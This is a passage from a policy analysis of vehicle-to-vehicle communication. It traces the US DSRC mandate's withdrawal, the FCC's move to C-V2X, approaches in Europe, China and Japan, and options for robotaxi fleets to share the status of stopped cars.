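- accept security and software updates over the air, with the owner's consent where appropriate
- have a firewall between the V2V unit and the rest of the car's electronics

The standard would not have required a car to do anything with the messages it received. NHTSA expected carmakers to add warnings voluntarily once the messages were available. It hoped to finish the rule in 2019 and phase it in from 2021, starting with half of new vehicles and reaching all of them in the third year.

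By then, DSRC had had its own radio band for almost two decades. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages civilian use of the American airwaves, reserved the 75 megahertz between 5.850 and 5.925 gigahertz for transport. Few carmakers used it. General Motors put DSRC in one Cadillac model in 2017. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would fit DSRC widely from 2021, but paused the plan a year later, citing a lack of commitment from other carmakers and a lack of government support for keeping the band. A market below the threshold would behave this way, although uncertainty about the band also discouraged investment.

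*Practical Considerations for Deployers of V2X* (2021) recounts how cable and wireless companies wanted the 5.9 GHz band for Wi-Fi while the transport industry argued over whether to use DSRC, C-V2X or both. The FCC observed in its draft decision, *Modernizing the 5.9 GHz Band* (2020), that DSRC had "barely been deployed" and that the spectrum had gone largely unused. In November 2020 it gave the lower 45 megahertz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and kept the upper 30 for transport, where C-V2X would replace DSRC.

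Carmakers objected to the reallocation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, had offered in April 2020 to deploy at least five million V2X radios within five years if the FCC kept the whole band for transport. In its *Statement on Petition to FCC to Reconsider Decision on Safety Spectrum* (2021), the Alliance asked the commission to reconsider and said its members remained committed to V2X. A federal appeals court upheld the reallocation in 2022, and the FCC rejected the Alliance's petition in *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024).

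NHTSA (2023) withdrew the proposed mandate on 20 November 2023, citing a new type of V2V radio and the FCC's changes to the rules for the band. The proposal's technical requirements all assumed DSRC, so NHTSA would have needed significant new analysis even to decide whether a standard was appropriate. It did not retract its view that V2V held "tremendous promise", or argue that better on-board sensors had made V2V unnecessary.

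Public opposition did not force the withdrawal either. Of the 492 comments on the proposal, more than 100 came from organisations, most of which broadly supported a mandate. More than 350 individuals also commented, and most were worried about hacking, privacy or the effects of radio waves on their health.

Each side can use this history. Supporters of a mandate can argue that the FCC took most of the band because NHTSA had acted too late and nobody was using it, and that the band would have been in heavy use by 2020 if NHTSA had required DSRC in 2010. Opponents can point out that the first C-V2X standard appeared in 2017, the same year as the proposal. On NHTSA's timetable, with 15 million sales a year, about 34 million cars would have carried DSRC by the end of 2023, just as the country was moving to C-V2X radios, which cannot receive DSRC messages.

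The European Union's experience with eCall strengthens the opponents' point. Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to include this system, which automatically phones the emergency services after a serious crash. It originally relied on second- and third-generation mobile networks, which operators are now closing, so the EU had to rewrite the rules for newer networks. Cars already on the road keep their old equipment. Requiring a function without specifying a type of radio would avoid some of this trouble, but two cars with different types of radio still could not exchange messages directly.

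### The end of DSRC in the United States

The FCC (2024) adopted final technical rules for C-V2X in November 2024. The 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), which represents carmakers and telecommunications companies that favour C-V2X, welcomed them in *The 5G Automotive Association applauds FCC adoption of C-V2X rules* (2024) as the end of a six-year process to permit the new radio, which it had begun with a request in November 2018.

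As of 5 December 2026, DSRC had not yet reached its legal end date of 14 December 2026. According to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), the two-year transition began when the rules appeared in the Federal Register on 13 December 2024. Road authorities have been unable to register new DSRC roadside units since 11 February 2025, and the commission will delete the remaining units from its licences on the final day.

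An extension looks unlikely. *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, lists six items for the commission's next meeting on 17 December, and none concerns DSRC. The commission's staff could still grant a waiver without a meeting, as they did in 2025 for licensees who missed an earlier paperwork deadline.

The change will affect few people. In early 2025, the FCC counted 124 active licensees and described DSRC deployment over two decades as extremely sparse. It had already given 28 licensees permission to use C-V2X before the final rules. The new rules determine which radio a vehicle may use in the band but do not require anyone to install it, so the first buyer still has the same problem as in 2017.

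The federal government has set deployment targets instead. ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) describes the C-V2X rules as a major step towards the Department of Transportation's National V2X Deployment Plan. The plan aims for V2X along a fifth of the national highway system by 2028 and all of it by 2036. If road authorities meet these targets, the first drivers with radios will at least have roadside units to communicate with, much as Templeton recommended.

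### Europe's rules for volunteers

The European Commission's C-ITS regulation of March 2019 would have kept installation voluntary, but set technical and security requirements for carmakers and road authorities that chose to install equipment. It specified the Wi-Fi-based radio for short distances and existing mobile networks for longer ones. It would have allowed newer radios later if they worked with the equipment already in use.

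That condition caused the same dispute as in the United States. Volkswagen and other companies that had invested in the Wi-Fi-based radio supported the regulation, while BMW, Deutsche Telekom and other backers of C-V2X opposed it. The European Parliament let the regulation through in April, but the member states' governments blocked it in July. It failed over the choice of radio, although it would not have forced anyone to buy one.

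The EU then amended its directive on intelligent transport systems in 2023. The amended directive requires member states to make certain road data, such as speed limits and roadworks, available digitally. It also provides for common rules on trust and security in C-ITS. Carmakers may still decide whether to fit a radio.

Without waiting for a mandate, Volkswagen began equipping cars to communicate with other vehicles in late 2019, starting with the Golf. Europeans have since bought more than two million equipped vehicles, according to Todisco and colleagues. This is the best evidence against the claim that a market can't start without a mandate. But two million is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 250 million cars in the EU. If the equipped cars were spread evenly, both cars would be equipped in only about one encounter in 16,000.

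Early owners of vehicles that can communicate get most of their benefit from roadside transmitters. Motorway operators in Austria and Germany send warnings from fixed units and roadworks trailers, so a driver can receive them from the first day of ownership. This success fits Templeton's principle better than it fits the argument for a mandate.

Safety ratings provide another incentive. Euro NCAP, which awards European cars up to five stars, announced plans in 2017 to reward V2X. It has since given credit for warnings of local hazards, which a car can also receive over the mobile network. Ratings are easier to revise than laws, and carmakers care about them because buyers do. But a carmaker can give up a few points and still earn five stars, so ratings can't guarantee that every car will have a V2X radio.

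Europe also has a legal precedent for sharing hazard warnings through servers. A 2013 EU regulation requires road operators and traffic-information companies to share data on eight kinds of dangerous event that they detect on major roads, including wrong-way drivers and unmanaged road blockages. BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo have joined public authorities in a voluntary scheme that exchanges these warnings between company servers. The scheme shows that competing carmakers will share data from their cars for a short list of safety hazards.

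### China's pilots and Japan's older radio

China chose its radio technology early, in 2018, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reserved the 20 megahertz from 5.905 to 5.925 gigahertz for the LTE version of C-V2X. The government then concentrated on roads and selected cities. In mid-2024 the ministry counted more than 8,700 roadside units, a small number for a country of China's size.

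A notice from five Chinese ministries in January 2024 comes closer to a mandate than anything in force in the United States or Europe. It invited cities to run trials until 2026 in which vehicles, roadside equipment and servers work together, and the ministries later chose 20 cities or groups of cities. Every participating vehicle must carry a C-V2X unit and a digital identity certificate. The target is for 50 per cent of new buses, taxis and official cars to have the unit. The notice only encourages makers to fit it in new private cars that have driver assistance.

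The Chinese approach deals with the first buyer's problem by starting with vehicles that public bodies own or license. Private carmakers also have an incentive to fit V2X, because the 2024 edition of China's crash-test programme, C-NCAP, added situations in which it can help. The notice sets conditions and targets but does not show how many crashes the equipment has prevented.

V2V has been on sale in Japan since 2015, when Toyota introduced ITS Connect. Fitting it is voluntary. It uses a 760-megahertz band, whose signals bend round buildings better than those at 5.9 gigahertz. Japan's communications ministry plans to add 30 megahertz at 5.9 gigahertz, the same frequencies that the United States kept for transport. Because Japan started early, it has cars with the older radio that will be unable to receive messages in the new band. The government has also tested roadside messages on the Shin-Tomei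 Expressway that can warn automated trucks of merging traffic.

### What the newest rules for driverless cars require

The UN rules of June 2026 permit vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication but do not require it. In its comments to NHTSA on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) quotes the principle that the rules should be "performance based and technology neutral". An automated driving system (ADS) must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, and its maker may choose the equipment. The maker has to include messages in its safety case only if it relies on them.

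The draft would have required an automated car to remain stationary after a collision until a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance objected that help may be a long way off in parts of the United States. The requirement would have made status messages more useful, because a car waiting an hour for an official could have signalled to other vehicles that it was not about to move.

The United States would need its own rulemaking to turn the UN text into law, and current federal plans take a similar approach. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, test them, and issue final rules before President Trump's term ends. In July 2026, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, also called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. These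 plans concern how a car behaves, so a company could meet such a standard with better software, a status message or both. No federal safety standard currently requires vehicle-to-vehicle communication.

Congress is considering a similar approach in the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, under which makers would prepare a safety case for each ADS. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the bill covers SAE Levels 3 to 5, which would bring SAE's automation levels into federal law for the first time. The bill also defines the minimal risk condition, and a legal definition would be a helpful starting point for a code that announces it.

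*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), a revised version of the bill, has sections on safety requirements, testing and the security of connected vehicles, but none devoted to V2V communication. Protecting a car's data connection does not require the car to communicate with other cars. A House committee approved a wider vehicle-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, on 21 May 2026, according to ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization*.

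### What the companies ask for

Driverless-car companies have focused on other requests. In *Hit the Road, Mac*, his testimony to the Senate, Farrah (2026) asked for a national framework for automated vehicles and based the safety argument on sensors. Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo and Zoox. He said that the sensors give a 360-degree view and can detect people and objects that obstructions hide from a human. A roof-mounted lidar can detect a person behind a low car, but the sensors cannot detect a car behind a solid building, where V2V would help most.

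Traditional carmakers have been more supportive of V2X but want freedom over how to use it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Automobile Manufacturers and Technology Companies Push FCC to Accelerate the Adoption*, the Alliance asked the FCC in September 2024 for rules flexible enough to let C-V2X keep evolving. In its comments on the UN draft, the Alliance similarly asked for standards that set a safety objective and let carmakers decide how to meet it.

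The Alliance also points out that American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable, because manufacturers certify their own cars. This would limit which status codes NHTSA could require. An "emergency stop" code could meet that requirement, but a "yielding" code probably could not, because it is much harder to test.

These positions serve the companies' interests. A robotaxi company that has spent billions on sensors gains little from telling lawmakers that sensors are not enough, and a carmaker would rather not pay for equipment that mainly helps other companies' customers. But their reluctance is also consistent with Templeton's view that V2V adds little to a well-equipped driverless car, so their testimony doesn't show which explanation is right.

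### Options for driverless fleets

A general mandate is a poor way to deal with robotaxis that block one another. It would take about 16 years to reach nearly all vehicles, and robotaxi companies could equip their own fleets much sooner. A mandate would mainly help at blind junctions, where radios in human-driven cars matter most. NHTSA would also have to choose between the LTE and 5G versions of C-V2X, and the experience of DSRC is a warning about that choice.

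A state could instead make communication a condition of its robotaxi permits. The condition would apply to every company at once, so none would have to start before the others, and the state could change it when it renewed the permits. In Texas, the state would have to make this decision, because its law does not let cities such as Austin regulate automated vehicles.

The legal position is less certain than the practical one. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicle design and equipment, while states and cities have regulated how people operate vehicles. A state could more easily defend a permit that requires prompt notice of a blocked lane than one that requires a particular radio, because the first looks more like an operating rule and the second like an equipment rule. Smart Cities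 Dive reports that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would stop states and cities from regulating vehicles whose ADS has a safety case on file with NHTSA, though it might spare rules for vehicles already in use. If Congress passes that language, permit conditions of either kind could be challenged in court.

Companies could also agree on a voluntary code. Only a few would have to take part, but it matters a great deal which ones. Suppose three companies have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a city's robotaxis, and the cars meet at random. The share of robotaxi encounters that involve two different companies is

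1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

If the smallest company stays out, encounters between the other two make up 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36 of all encounters, so the code covers two-thirds of the encounters between companies. If the largest stays out, that share falls to 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the code covers only one-ninth of the encounters between companies.

The largest company also has the weakest reason to join, because only 40 per cent of its cars' encounters with other robotaxis involve a competitor, compared with 90 per cent for the smallest. An industry association could organise a code, but Farrah's list of members does not include Tesla, whose Cybercab was in both of the Austin standoffs. A code among the members alone would not have covered every car in either standoff.

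The fourth option is to require companies to publish the status of their stopped cars through a server. Scooter companies already do something similar. In 2018, Los Angeles began requiring them, as a condition of their permits, to report on their vehicles in a common format, the Mobility Data Specification. The format includes a short list of vehicle states, such as available, on a trip and out of service. Some riders' advocates objected that the location data could reveal where people had been, and the same concern would apply to robotaxi passengers.

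Messages reporting stopped cars would require very little data. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars logged 1,593 long stops in 11 hours. One message at the start of each stop and one at the end would have come to about five a minute. Other companies could have used them to route their cars around blocked streets, and dispatchers could have done the same for ambulances. Waymo had to compile the figures for its regulator afterwards anyway.

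Publishing a stop only when it blocks a lane for longer than, say, a minute would protect most passengers' privacy, because ordinary pick-ups would not appear. However, this would leave out the fast-changing codes that need direct radio, and the server may fail in the same emergency that strands the cars.

| Option | Vehicles covered | Effect on deadlocks | Effect on crashes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
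| General mandate | All new cars, and nearly all cars after about 16 years | Large, but late | Potentially the largest | May fix the wrong radio in law |
| Permit condition | All robotaxis in a state | Large, if it includes a rule for who goes first | Small, because human-driven cars are outside it | Congress may override it |
| Voluntary code | Fleets that join | Depends on the largest company | Small | Companies can leave or never join |
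| Publication through servers | Stopped robotaxis | Moderate: others can avoid the blockage or help to clear it | Very small | Delay, privacy and dependence on networks |

The last option describes what companies would have to share, and a permit could require them to share it. That combination has the best case at present because it needs no new radio, uses information that the companies already hold, and addresses documented problems with blocked streets and ambulances. Federal money is also available for related systems. FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026) describes grants that can cover the full cost of projects to share real-time safety data along highways that cross several states.

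A state that tried this could write status codes that work over either a server or a direct radio. If robotaxi companies later fitted C-V2X, they could broadcast the same codes without renegotiating their meanings. The state could also count how often a published code helped another vehicle avoid a blockage, and how often the codes were wrong. NHTSA had no such records from driverless fleets when it proposed its mandate in 2017, and would need them before proposing another.
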